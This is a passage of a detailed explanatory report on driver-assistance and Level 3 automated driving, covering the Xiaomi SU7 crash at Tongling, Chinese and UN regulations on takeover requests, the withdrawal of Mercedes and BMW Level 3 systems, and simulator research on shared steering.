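The version of the SU7 that crashed had cameras and one forward radar but no lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and works well in the dark. An industry insider told 36Kr that camera-based systems like this can detect objects on a motorway up to about 100 metres away but become much less reliable beyond 60 metres.

If those figures apply to the SU7, it was going too fast to stop within the distance at which it could detect an obstacle. From 116 km/h, it needed 65 metres to stop even if it began braking hard at once. With a driver who takes 2.1 seconds to respond, it needed 133 metres. Such a driver could have stopped within 60 metres only if the car had been travelling at about 66 km/h or less.

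One remedy is a longer detection range, and another is slowing down. If its software could recognise roadworks from cones, signs or a map, the car could have slowed down before it detected the barrier.

Automatic emergency braking did not intervene. Xiaomi said the system did not support that type of obstacle, which the company described as a water-filled barrier. According to TechNode, the system could brake for a stationary vehicle at up to 120 km/h at night, but ignored cones, barriers and guardrails because reacting to them might cause false braking. Uber and Ford had made similar choices for the same reason.

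So one part of the car had identified an obstacle and begun to slow down, while the part that could brake hardest did not respond to that kind of obstacle. Xiaomi's manual listed construction materials among the things its collision warning might miss. An engineer told 36Kr that most drivers don't remember such lists while driving. The driver's mother said her daughter had assured her that the technology was proven. If so, the daughter probably did not know that the car would brake hard for a parked lorry but not for a barrier.

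### Who was driving at the moment of impact

According to the log, the driver had been in control for 1 to 3 seconds when the car hit the barrier. If statistics counted only crashes in which the system was on at impact, this one would be recorded as a human driver's crash. So would many of the Tesla crashes at emergency scenes, where Autopilot typically disengaged just before impact.

Regulators and carmakers therefore check whether the system was on during a set period before impact. NHTSA requires carmakers to report qualifying crashes if a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. In its own safety statistics, Tesla has counted a crash as involving Autopilot if the system was on within the last 5 seconds. The Tongling crash would be included under either rule.

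A short reporting window can leave out crashes that a handoff helped to cause. Drivers may need 20 seconds or more to steady a car after taking over, so a driver who runs off the road 8 seconds after a handoff may still be struggling to control the car. A 5-second window would miss that crash. A 30-second window would include it, but would also include an unrelated collision on a slip road after a driver switched the system off at an exit. For a public database the longer window is better, because analysts can remove irrelevant crashes but can't recover ones that nobody reported. They also need to know when the system switched off, what caused it to switch off and how much warning the driver got.

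According to Xiaomi's log, the driver's own steering and braking ended the assistance. The log therefore doesn't support the suspicion, sometimes raised by late handoffs, that the carmaker programmed the car to switch off before impact so that the driver would take the blame. But blame can shift to the driver without any such intention, because the record ends with "manual control".

Chinese law already made the driver responsible, since every system on sale was Level 2 or lower. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on 7 September 2026 that gives courts clearer instructions about the carmaker's part in such crashes. Under the opinion, victims can claim against both the driver and the manufacturer or seller when a defect and a driver's mistake together cause harm.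 Courts can also order companies to hand over complete records from the car, which would reduce reliance on the extracts companies choose to publish.

A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, published in August 2026, would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while an automated driving function is active. It would treat a Level 2 car as an ordinary car. For Level 3 cars, responsibility would depend heavily on what counts as "active". If a car prompts its driver to take over and she touches the wheel 2 seconds before it crosses a red light, the function may no longer be active when the violation happens. The final law or its implementing rules would need to cover enough of the time before the violation to include the reason she had to take over.

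### What China changed for driver assistance

The crash added to pressure for rules that regulators were already preparing. The industry ministry had begun work on a mandatory Level 2 standard in 2024. On 25 February 2025, a month before the crash, the ministry and the market regulator tightened their oversight of driver assistance and software updates, as CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission* describes.

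Advertising changed first. In *脱手五秒就报警*, the car blogger 车德钢 (2026) writes that the ministry told nearly 60 company representatives at a meeting on 16 April 2025 not to exaggerate what their systems could do. Companies dropped or softened the term "intelligent driving". Xiaomi's "Intelligent Driving Pro" became "Assisted Driving Pro", and Tesla's Chinese website replaced "FSD" with "Tesla Assisted Driving".

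The ministry published a draft of the Level 2 standard in September 2025. Li (2025) reported in *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems* that the draft aimed to curb claims such as "zero takeover". Regulators approved the final standard, GB 47955-2026, on 27 June 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026), 70 per cent of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 had Level 2 systems.

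Older designs may stay on sale for some time. Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard* reported that, under the April 2026 draft, new models would have to comply fully within 13 months of the standard taking effect, and already approved models within 25 months. If the final text kept those periods, the deadlines fall in early 2028 and early 2029.

The standard requires cars to monitor both the driver's hands and gaze. According to 车德钢, a driver who looks away gets alerts after 5, 8 and 13 seconds, the same times as in UN Regulation 171. If the driver has not taken over within 10 seconds of the last alert, the car brings itself to a stop. The UN rules allow only 5 seconds before the car must begin stopping. Three escalated alerts within 30 minutes, or one automatic stop, lock the driver out of the system for at least half an hour. The lockout is a sensible response to drivers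 who learn to satisfy each warning and then look away again, as Tesla's drivers did.

It isn't clear that any of this would have helped at Tongling, where the driver responded almost at once. A more relevant requirement, described by 车德钢, is that a car travelling at 80 km/h must recognise a stationary obstacle 120 metres ahead and brake smoothly to a stop. This takes only about a quarter of the deceleration of hard braking. A car that detected the Tongling barrier from 120 metres could have stopped from 116 km/h with a little over half that of hard braking. But passing the test at 80 km/h doesn't show that a system can do the same at 116 km/h in the dark, and the test's relevance to Tongling depends heavily on whether its obstacles include barriers as well as cars. The rule specifies only the result, so carmakers can meet it without lidar.

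Companies must also pass track tests, road tests and a document review, according to 新京报's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), which draws on the ministry's account. The standard requires data recording too. Separately, automatic emergency braking becomes mandatory for light vehicles on 1 January 2028, according to SESEC's *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China*. The SU7 already had automatic emergency braking, so requiring it will do little in crashes like this one unless the system must also recognise barriers.

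### The first Level 3 permits

In December 2025, the ministry gave its first Level 3 permits to two electric saloons. One, from Changan, could drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic on certain roads in Chongqing. The other, from BAIC's Arcfox brand, could do so at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing.

A late warning is much less dangerous at these low speeds. Under hard braking, a car stops in about 12 metres from 50 km/h and 31 metres from 80 km/h, both well within the 60 metres at which 36Kr's insider considered camera-based detection reliable. The car can therefore stop for an obstacle it detects late without needing the driver.

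A mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026, followed on 30 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires these systems to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver, and a Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver can take over. TechNode reported that Chinese guidelines from September 2024 had already suggested at least 10 seconds between a warning and the driver taking control. At the SU7's speed, a car travels 322 metres in 10 seconds, roughly three to five times the distance at which the SU7 warned its driver.

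## Level 3 cars and the ten-second handoff in UN rules

The ten seconds that Chinese guidelines suggest for a handoff also appear in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the main international rules for Level 3 cars. After a takeover request, the car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it may start to stop by itself. This does not guarantee the driver ten seconds before the car reaches a hazard.

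The regulation covers motorways and similar roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. Its original version let the car drive itself at up to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, but only for cars that can change lanes by themselves to reach a safer place to stop. While the system is on, it must handle every situation, including its own failures.

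### From automated driving to a stop

The rules amount to a set of states, with conditions for moving from one to the next.

| State | What starts it | What the car does | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving | The driver switches it on and all conditions hold | Does all the driving | A takeover request, or the driver taking over |
| Availability warning | Fewer than two signs in 30 seconds that the driver is available | Keeps driving and warns her | She responds, or a request follows within 15 seconds |
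| Takeover request | The system nears a limit or fails, or the driver is unavailable | Keeps driving; makes the request more insistent within 4 seconds | She takes over, or the car starts to stop after at least 10 seconds |
| Minimum risk manoeuvre | No takeover, or a severe failure | Switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop | She takes over, or the car is stationary |
| Emergency manoeuvre | A collision that gentler braking could not avoid | Brakes as hard as necessary or swerves | The danger passes, or she takes over |

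The driver can switch the system on only if she is in her seat with her belt fastened. If she unbuckles it or leaves the seat for more than a second, the car must ask her to take over.

The car takes longer to detect whether the driver is available. It must have detected two separate signs within the last 30 seconds, such as a blink, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or a touch on a control that only the driver uses. These signs suggest that she is awake and within reach of the wheel, but they don't show whether she knows what is on the road. A driver absorbed in a film would pass easily. This is consistent with Level 3, which allows her to look away, but it means that the car begins every handoff with no measure of how much she will have to catch up on.

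The limits also allow a long delay when a driver falls asleep. Suppose she nods off at 130 km/h just after giving two signs that she is available. The car may take 30 seconds to classify her as unavailable, warn her for 15 more and then wait 10 after the takeover request before braking. It stops after 64 seconds, having travelled about 2.1 kilometres. A manufacturer can make the car react much sooner, for example when the camera detects that her eyes have closed. Under the UN rules for Level 2, a car must begin stopping 18 seconds after the driver looks away, because no one else is watching the road. The longer wait at Level 3 is safe only if the car can drive without her.

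### Getting the driver's attention and checking it

A takeover request must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. The visual signal includes a picture of hands on a steering wheel. Within 4 seconds the request must intensify and, if the car is moving, add a vibration. The car must also stop any film or game on its own screens, but it can't control whether the driver is reading a book, using a phone or sitting in a position to drive. One participant on Volvo's test track had her feet up on the seat.

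Once the driver holds the wheel, the car may switch off automated driving only if it confirms that she is attentive. She counts as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road ahead or the mirrors, or if her head is turned mainly towards the driving. This check addresses a problem seen in the Gothenburg experiment, where drivers took back control while they were still looking at the dashboard more than usual. Like every gaze monitor, it can't measure whether she understands what she sees.

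The driver can also take over by pressing the off switch, which must be protected against accidental presses, by steering firmly enough to override the car, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Engineers could not sensibly block all of these until she had looked around for long enough, because she might be reacting to a danger that the car has missed.

Some of the regulation's details would prevent failures that occurred in Level 2 cars. The driver's braking overrides the system only if it slows the car more than the system does. In the Xiaomi crash, by contrast, the driver's light braking may have replaced stronger braking by the car. The regulation also allows the system to stay on during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed.

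When the system switches off, it must not leave cruise control or lane-keeping running. This prevents a situation that caught some Tesla drivers unprepared, in which the car held its speed but no longer steered. The regulation exempts emergency systems such as automatic emergency braking, which must stay on, and a steering aid that fades out while the driver gets used to steering again.

The driver must also be able to tell which state the car is in without studying a display. A signal near her line of sight, such as a light on the steering wheel rim, shows that the car is driving and changes when a takeover request begins. A sound accompanies the switch to manual driving unless an audible request came first. These signals show clearly who is driving but give little information about why the car has requested a takeover, which the driver needs to know to look in the right place.

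### An unanswered request at 130 km/h

At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in the ten seconds after a takeover request. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres to stop, for a total of about 19 seconds and 524 metres.

For a speed *v* in metres per second, the distance in metres is:

distance = 10*v* + *v*² / (2 × 4)

The table applies this to the top speeds of the BMW and Mercedes systems described below and to the regulation's maximum. The last column gives the minimum range the car's forward sensors need to detect things reliably.

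| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance | Total | Minimum sensor range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 46 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m | 83 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 150 m |

These distances are rounded illustrations. They would be shorter if the car slowed down during the request, which it may do. They would be longer if it braked more gently than 4 m/s², the maximum for ordinary stops, or waited more than ten seconds, since the regulation sets that as a minimum but gives no general maximum. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, the car may begin to stop immediately and brake harder.

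The car must stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, such as on the hard shoulder, or in its own lane if it can't reach a safer place. It should normally wait 3 seconds after starting the manoeuvre before changing lanes, to give other drivers some notice. Once stopped, it stays there with its hazard lights on until someone drives it away, and the system will not work again until the driver next starts the car.

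Stopping in a live lane carries limited risk in a traffic jam at 60 km/h, though the jam may clear while the car is stopped. It is far more dangerous in free-flowing traffic, as the deaths of two Tesla drivers in stationary cars show. This is a good reason to require cars to be able to change lanes if they drive themselves above 60 km/h, but they may still have no gap to move into or no hard shoulder to stop on.

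### Planned limits and sudden hazards

The regulation distinguishes planned events, which are known in advance, from those detected on the way. The driver's motorway exit is a planned event, so the car must make its request early enough to stop before the exit if she doesn't respond. Under the assumptions above, a car travelling at 130 km/h must make the request at least 524 metres before the exit, or 14.5 seconds at constant speed. That is well over the 8.7 seconds that Liang and colleagues' averages suggest.

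Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle or a load falling from a lorry. For these events, the car must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem, and nothing guarantees the driver a particular amount of time. At 130 km/h, a car with the minimum sensor range might detect a blocked lane 150 metres ahead, 4.2 seconds before reaching it. If the driver took over after 2.7 seconds, roughly the average in the largest collection of experiments, she would have 1.5 seconds left to understand the scene and avoid the obstacle.

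The car therefore has to deal with sudden hazards itself. From any speed at which it drives itself, it must be able to stop before reaching a stationary vehicle or a blockage in its lane. This requirement determines how far its sensors must reach. Braking at 5 m/s² from 130 km/h takes 130 metres, so a range of 150 metres leaves about half a second for the software to react. If rain or a slippery surface makes stopping in time impossible, the car must lower its maximum speed.

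Neither the Ford nor the Xiaomi described earlier had to meet this standard, since both were Level 2 cars. At the Xiaomi's speed of 116 km/h, the minimum range would be 122 metres, which is probably beyond the range of its cameras.

The rules set a precise test for vehicles that cut in. The car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact, measured when the other vehicle's wheel is 30 centimetres over the line, is more than:

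relative speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

In the roadworks example, suppose the van pulls out while travelling 10 metres a second (36 km/h) more slowly than the car. The threshold is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.2 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 12 metres. The car must avoid the van if the gap is larger than that, the van keeps its speed, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, which is barely enough time for a driver who was reading to look up.

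If the car has already asked the driver to take over because of the lane closure, it still has to brake for the van, because it remains responsible for new hazards until she takes control.

In a defined test at speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in front of it. Above that speed, it only has to try to reduce the potential for a collision. For situations without a specific test, the benchmark is a competent and careful human driver.

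### Drive Pilot and Personal Pilot

Mercedes-Benz and BMW sold Level 3 systems in Germany. Mercedes offered Drive Pilot in the S-Class and the electric EQS from 2022, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, and won approval to raise the system's top speed to 95 km/h at the end of 2024. BMW added Personal Pilot L3 to the 7 Series in March 2024 as a €6,000 option. It worked at up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated carriageways, which in practice limited it to traffic jams and slow-moving traffic.

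In the United States, WardsAuto reports, Drive Pilot worked only in California and Nevada and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h).

In Germany, the driver could read or watch a film while either system was on, but could not climb into the back or go to sleep. Engineers call someone in this position a "fallback-ready user". Connected Automated Driving's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025) gives SAE's example of a car in a traffic jam that encounters emergency crews directing everyone to an exit. The car signals the user to take over, and the user becomes the driver.

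German law set out the driver's duties before these cars went on sale. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists two changes to the Road Traffic Act, one in 2017 for automated driving and one in 2021 for driverless cars at Level 4. Under the 2017 rules, the driver may turn her attention away from the traffic and the controls, but she must stay alert enough to take over without undue delay when the car prompts her. She must do the same unprompted if she notices, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

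The duty to notice the obvious is hard to apply to a driver who is allowed to watch a film. She would probably have to react if she felt a tyre burst, but it is less clear whether she should notice that the lane markings have disappeared. The statute also doesn't define "without undue delay" in seconds. A driver who takes nine seconds has acted before the car may normally start its minimum risk manoeuvre, but a court could still ask why she took that long.

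In Germany, a car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable to the victims of a Level 3 crash whether or not anyone made a mistake, and the compulsory insurer normally pays. The 2017 law doubled the cap on this liability for crashes caused by automated driving, to €10 million for all deaths and injuries in one event. The driver is also liable unless she can show she was not at fault, which should be easier if she used the system as intended and responded promptly. The manufacturer may have to pay if a defect caused the crash, and the insurer can try to recover its costs from the company. The common claim that the manufacturer is liable for a Level 3 crash leaves out the keeper and the driver, and WardsAuto's description of Level 3 as a system in which "the vehicle assumes legal responsibility for driving" doesn't identify who pays damages.

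Such cases will often depend on the car's records. Regulation 157 requires the car to store each takeover request and the reason for it, how the driver ended the automation, and whether the car began an emergency or minimum risk manoeuvre. That covers much of what was missing from the public record of the Tongling crash. But the timestamps only need to be accurate to within a second, so they may not show who was in control in the last moments before a crash.

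### Why Mercedes and BMW dropped their systems

Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class in early 2026, and BMW dropped its Level 3 system from the 7 Series that spring. Neither company publicly gave drivers' failure to take over as a reason.

BMW said it dropped Level 3 because of limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand, heise reports. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* points to the cost of lidar and the system's inability to work at normal motorway speeds. The system cost €6,000 and let drivers read in traffic jams. BMW's newer Level 2 system costs €1,450 in the iX3 and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h if they keep watching the road. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had reconsidered Level 3's value to customers and the difficulty of certifying it state by state in the US.

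These commercial and regulatory reasons are credible, but part of the cost comes from what a safe handoff requires. A Level 2 car can rely on its driver as soon as something breaks, while a Level 3 car may have to keep steering and braking until its driver has put down a book, or stop without her help. WardsAuto reports that turning Mercedes's new Level 2 system into Level 3 would mainly require fully redundant steering, braking and power supplies. The low speeds that put customers off also limited the sensor range the car needed and the distance it would travel if nobody responded.

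So the handoff problem probably helped make Level 3 expensive and narrow, even if nobody withdrew it because handoffs went wrong. The withdrawals are not evidence of how well or badly drivers took over in these cars.

Mercedes has since focused on supervised driving, in which the driver must watch the road. Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*, reports that the company will offer hands-free motorway driving at up to 130 km/h in Germany from the end of 2026. DeMattia, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, gives a limit of 85 mph (137 km/h) for the American version.

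The UN rules have moved in the same direction. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed rules that let Level 2 cars do more. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which reported the endorsement in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), called the technology risky. Its automation specialist, Mütze, had argued in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* that regulators should prohibit both features at Level 2 until scientists agree that they are safe. In one respect, the Level 2 systems replacing Level 3 are more demanding for drivers, who have to supervise at 130 km/h, whereas BMW's Level 3 customers could look away at 60 km/h.

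### What the new UN regulation expects of a fallback user

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a much broader regulation on automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, provisionally numbered 185, covers cars with and without a human driver, in cities as well as on motorways.

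The regulation is still a draft as of December 2026 and can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. According to the formal treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General notified the member countries on 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. Countries that object or opt out will not have to apply it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had given a shorter estimate of about a month for it to come into force.

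Unlike Regulation 157, the draft relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its "safety case" and its monitoring of cars in use than on strict tests with pass marks, according to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. This approach suits a regulation that has to cover both a traffic-jam system and a robotaxi, but it makes the quality of a handoff depend more on the manufacturer's evidence and the authority's ability to question it.

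The draft divides automated driving features into type 1, which can call on a "fallback user" to take over, and type 2, which can't. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) explains that both types must aim to stop in a safe place when they leave the conditions they were built for. On this reading, a manufacturer can't treat the fallback user as a substitute for a safe stop.

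One provision concerns whether the user is looking at "the driving task relevant area". The accompanying guidance divides this area into zones, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists as the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Depending on the feature and the situation, she may need to have looked at one zone or several.

Requiring the driver to look at several zones would improve on checking only whether she faces forward, since a driver about to change lanes needs to check a mirror. But if a glance at any one zone were enough, and the instrument display were that zone, the rule could be worse than Regulation 157, because the car could count a driver as ready when she was only reading the takeover request.

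The car must also give the user enough information to take over. Under a proposed explanation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the car should present this information continuously, for example through ambient lighting, warning lights or a change in the dashboard's colour. Such signals can show that the car is performing less well than usual, but they can't identify a specific hazard, such as a van about to pull out from the left.

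In the same set of documents, the European Commission proposed that participants in manufacturers' tests should represent the system's future users in behaviour and skill, and should not all be engineers. Manufacturers would also have to consider how many participants they need, and would be encouraged to explain their calculations. This guidance is sensible, given how many takeover experiments have used carmakers' own employees, but it creates no new obligations.

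### Falling back to supervised driving

In December 2025, Germany and the UK proposed allowing an automated car to fall back to assisted driving instead of handing over completely, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. After a takeover request, a Level 3 driver would supervise while the car kept steering and controlling its speed. By May 2026, the working group had listed such transitions for future work. Regulation 157 still forbids the car from making this switch automatically.

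There is a reasonable case for the change. Drivers steer unsteadily for a while after a period of automation, and a car that keeps itself in its lane would do some of the steering for them. When a motorway system reaches the end of its approved stretch of road, the driver could also continue with the assistance she would have switched on anyway.

She may not realise that her role has changed, because the car would feel much the same before and after the switch. Before it, she was allowed to read; afterwards, she alone would be responsible for watching the road. If she looked up, saw that the car was still steering and returned to her book, nobody would be watching for a stopped vehicle that the assistance system might not respond to. A clear handoff to manual driving at least lets her tell from the wheel and pedals that she is now driving.

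One compromise would be to allow assistance only after the driver has put her hands on the wheel, looked at the road for some time and deliberately accepted the new mode. The car would need to keep driving at the Level 3 standard until then. The driver would still get steadier steering, but she would not have to supervise the car before agreeing to do so.

### The dispute over Level 3

Level 3 addresses Bainbridge's complaint about monitoring well. Drivers can do something else until the car signals that they are needed, so they don't have to watch a machine that rarely fails. In the Volvo test-track results, drivers who could look away until a request came did better than those who had to supervise, which suggests that a clear change of role can be easier for people than constant readiness.

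The objection is that the driver's role makes little sense. The driver is hardly needed if the car can stop safely whenever she fails to respond. If it can't, safety depends on her response, and some people will not be ready in ten seconds. In Gothenburg, even drivers who had taken over by the ten-second mark were not yet watching the road as much as drivers normally do.

A defender of Level 3 can accept much of this and reply that the car needs the driver to continue the journey, not to keep it safe. If the car can't drive through a lane closure, it can stop before it and let the driver take over. This defence works if the stop is safe and rarely necessary. It is fairly convincing in a 60 km/h traffic jam. At 130 km/h it depends on whether the car can reach the hard shoulder, and on whether other drivers react well to a car that slows down in front of them for no visible reason.

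Bainbridge's other concern, fading skill, applies more strongly to Level 3 than to Level 2. A driver who spends most of her motorway time reading gets less practice, and a carefully timed takeover request can't make up for that. The car will also tend to return control in roadworks or bad weather, when driving is hardest.

There are also no large independent studies of how owners behave after months with a Level 3 car, and weak sales have limited the experience such studies could draw on. Nobody therefore knows how well an owner working on a laptop responds to her first request to take over in three months.

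Despite the withdrawals, some companies plan to sell such systems. General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would offer "eyes-off" motorway driving from 2028, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ. China has permitted its first two Level 3 models. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it is working on a future version for speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph). The higher speed would remove the main complaint about Drive Pilot, that it was useful only in slow traffic. Under Regulation 157, the new version would also need sensors with a reliable forward range of 150 metres and the ability to change lanes by itself while coming to a stop.

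## Steering shared between driver and car

A Level 3 handoff gives the whole job of driving to a person who may have been reading ten seconds earlier. Some researchers would rather avoid the handoff by having the driver and the car steer together all the time. In haptic (touch-based) shared control, a motor pushes the steering wheel towards the angle the car's software has calculated while the driver pushes it towards the angle she wants, and the front wheels follow the resulting angle.

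The steering wheel then carries information both ways between driver and car. Griffiths and Gillespie's early paper on the idea, *Shared Control Between Human and Machine*, described the wheel as a display of the automation's intentions, which the driver can follow or override. In the roadworks example, suppose the software has failed to interpret the cones and plans to continue straight. When the driver steers right to make room for the van, she feels the wheel pull back to the left and can tell that the car is not planning to avoid the van. But she feels this only once she starts to steer, so a driver who waits for the car to act, as some did on Volvo's test track, would feel nothing unusual.

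### How hard the car pushes

David Abbink, Mark Mulder and colleagues at Delft University of Technology have worked on shared control for cars since 2002. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, divide the car's part into two steps. The software first works out the best wheel angle, as it would if the car were driving alone. It then converts the difference between that angle and the actual one into a force. The simplest rule makes the motor behave like a spring:

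torque = *K* × (*θ*car − *θ*)

Torque is turning force, measured in newton metres (N·m). *θ*car is the software's target wheel angle and *θ* is the actual angle, both in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). *K* is the stiffness of the spring. The driver is steering by hand if *K* is zero, and the car is steering itself if *K* is so large that nobody can turn the wheel away from *θ*car.

Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, used a weak and a strong setting in a simulator. The table applies both settings to the roadworks, where the car steers straight ahead and the driver wants to hold the wheel 20 degrees (0.349 radians) to the right. The table leaves out the wheel's tendency to centre itself.

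| | Weak setting | Strong setting |
|---|---|---|
| Stiffness *K* | 5.96 N·m per radian | 18.46 N·m per radian |
| Torque she must resist at 20 degrees | 2.1 N·m | 6.4 N·m |
| Force at the rim of a 38 cm wheel | 11 newtons | 34 newtons |
| How far she turns the wheel with 3 N·m | 29 degrees | 9 degrees |

At the strong setting, she has to pull about as hard as she would to hold up a 3.5 kg weight. She can do that, but if she expected the wheel to turn freely, her first pull will move the car much less than she intended. Designers can also cap the motor's torque. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) describes a University of Tokyo simulator that capped it at 5 N·m so that the driver could always overpower the motor.

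The stiffness can change during a drive. Delft's lane-keeping system became stiffer as the car got closer to the edge of its lane. For a sudden obstacle, the Delft researchers instead loosened the wheel around the angle that led straight into it, which made it easier to swerve to either side. The driver chose the side, and the guidance then helped her complete the manoeuvre. In a simulator, drivers with this system crashed less often than unaided drivers and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner. A car at 110 km/h travels about 3 metres in that time.

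### When the guidance is wrong

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested what happens when the car steers badly. Forty-eight people drove at 60 km/h in a simulator, and pedestrians, deer or vehicles entered their lane about one second ahead. The automation steered left around the obstacle. A third of the drivers had the weak setting and a third the strong one. For the rest, their own steering had no effect during the manoeuvre, although they could still feel the motor moving the wheel.

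The experimenters told all participants that the automation would always help. It worked correctly for the first eight obstacles, but in the last trial it either failed to react to an obstacle or swerved into oncoming traffic when the car's lane was clear.

| Collisions | Weak setting | Strong setting | Driver's steering ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation steers correctly | 29 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
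| Automation misses the obstacle | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Automation swerves into oncoming traffic | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Drivers who could easily correct the car's mistakes could also easily disrupt a correct manoeuvre. The results for missed obstacles are less certain, because the differences between the groups could be due to chance. If the differences are real, they probably reflect what drivers had come to expect, since the automation never switched on in that trial and no driver had to steer against the motor.

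*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) is a written debate in which Joost de Winter, also at Delft, uses these figures to argue against shared steering and Abbink argues for it. In traded control, the driver and the car take turns, as in a handoff. De Winter imagines 1,000 emergencies in which the automation steers correctly 99 per cent of the time and dangerously 1 per cent of the time. At the experiment's collision rates, there would be 10 crashes if the car ignored the driver, 55 with the strong setting and 228 with the weak setting.

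The arithmetic is right, but it counts dangerous swerves only as a share of emergencies. A real car could swerve when there is no emergency, as the car in the experiment did, at any point in a journey. Because emergencies are rare, even a very low rate of false swerves per kilometre could produce as many false swerves as emergencies. If the two were equally common, 1,000 of each would cause about 600 crashes with the weak setting, 920 with the strong one and 1,000 with the driver's steering ignored. The best setting therefore depends on how often the automation swerves for no reason, which a simulator experiment can't measure. These crash rates are also very rough, because each failure group had only eight drivers.

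### When the guidance stops

De Winter and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Frank Flemisch and colleagues (2008) in which the sensors failed without warning just before a bend. Everyone who had let the car drive itself left the road, while those who had shared the steering stayed in their lane. This is the best evidence for Abbink's main claim, that people recover faster from a failure if they are already steering. De Winter objects that a complete sensor failure at the worst possible moment is very unlikely.

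Shared steering still has a disadvantage compared with ordinary driving. In another simulator, 32 people drove at 100 km/h in a lane 3.6 metres wide, with different kinds of guidance that switched off 41 metres before a bend. The table shows each driver's largest distance from the lane centre, averaged across drivers.

| Guidance | Similar bend with guidance working | Bend after guidance stopped |
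|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
| Only when the car is heading more than 0.5 m off centre | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
| Continuous | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Continuous, twice as strong | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

Drivers did worst after losing the guidance that had helped them most. They had become used to a wheel that did some of the steering, and they steered wrongly without it. The effect lasted only a few moments, and a car 1.8 metres wide is still inside its lane when it is 0.68 metres off centre. But each person had driven for only about seven minutes with each kind of guidance, so we can learn little from the experiment about someone who has relied on it for a year.

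### A horse, or a guard rail

Flemisch and colleagues compared shared steering to riding a horse, an idea known as the H-mode. A rider with loose reins lets the horse choose its path and feels through the reins what it is doing. A rider who wants a particular path shortens the reins and directs the horse. Abbink and colleagues describe a flight simulator that worked this way. With loose reins, the stick was stiff around the position set by the automation. If the pilot kept firm pressure on the stick, it became softer and the pilot took most of the control.

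The comparison with horse riding helps explain how control can shift gradually, but it is less useful for deciding how stiff a steering wheel should be. De Winter points out that riding takes considerable skill and injures many people. A rider also gets to know one horse over years, whereas a software update can change how a car responds overnight.

Other systems act like a guard rail, leaving the steering to the driver until she gets close to danger. One example is the guidance in the table that starts only beyond half a metre. It prevented large errors as well as continuous guidance did, and drivers had no trouble when it stopped, but some found its sudden pushes annoying. Automatic emergency braking is a more extreme example, since it acts only when a crash is imminent.

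In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) compared three ways of dividing control between driver and automation, with 11 drivers at 36 km/h. In one, the driver switched the automation on and off with a button. In another, the automation took over when it predicted a collision. In the third, the two shared the wheel. Each run had ten obstacles, and the experimenters hid two from the driver and two others from the car.

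Shared steering gave the best results overall. The button worked worst when the car missed an obstacle, and the automatic takeover worked worst when the driver could not see one. However, the shared arrangements sometimes led to collisions with obstacles that both the driver and the car could detect. For four obstacles in every ten, either the driver or the car could not detect the obstacle. That is far more than on a real road, and it favours any arrangement that lets each compensate for what the other misses.

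### Working out what the driver wants

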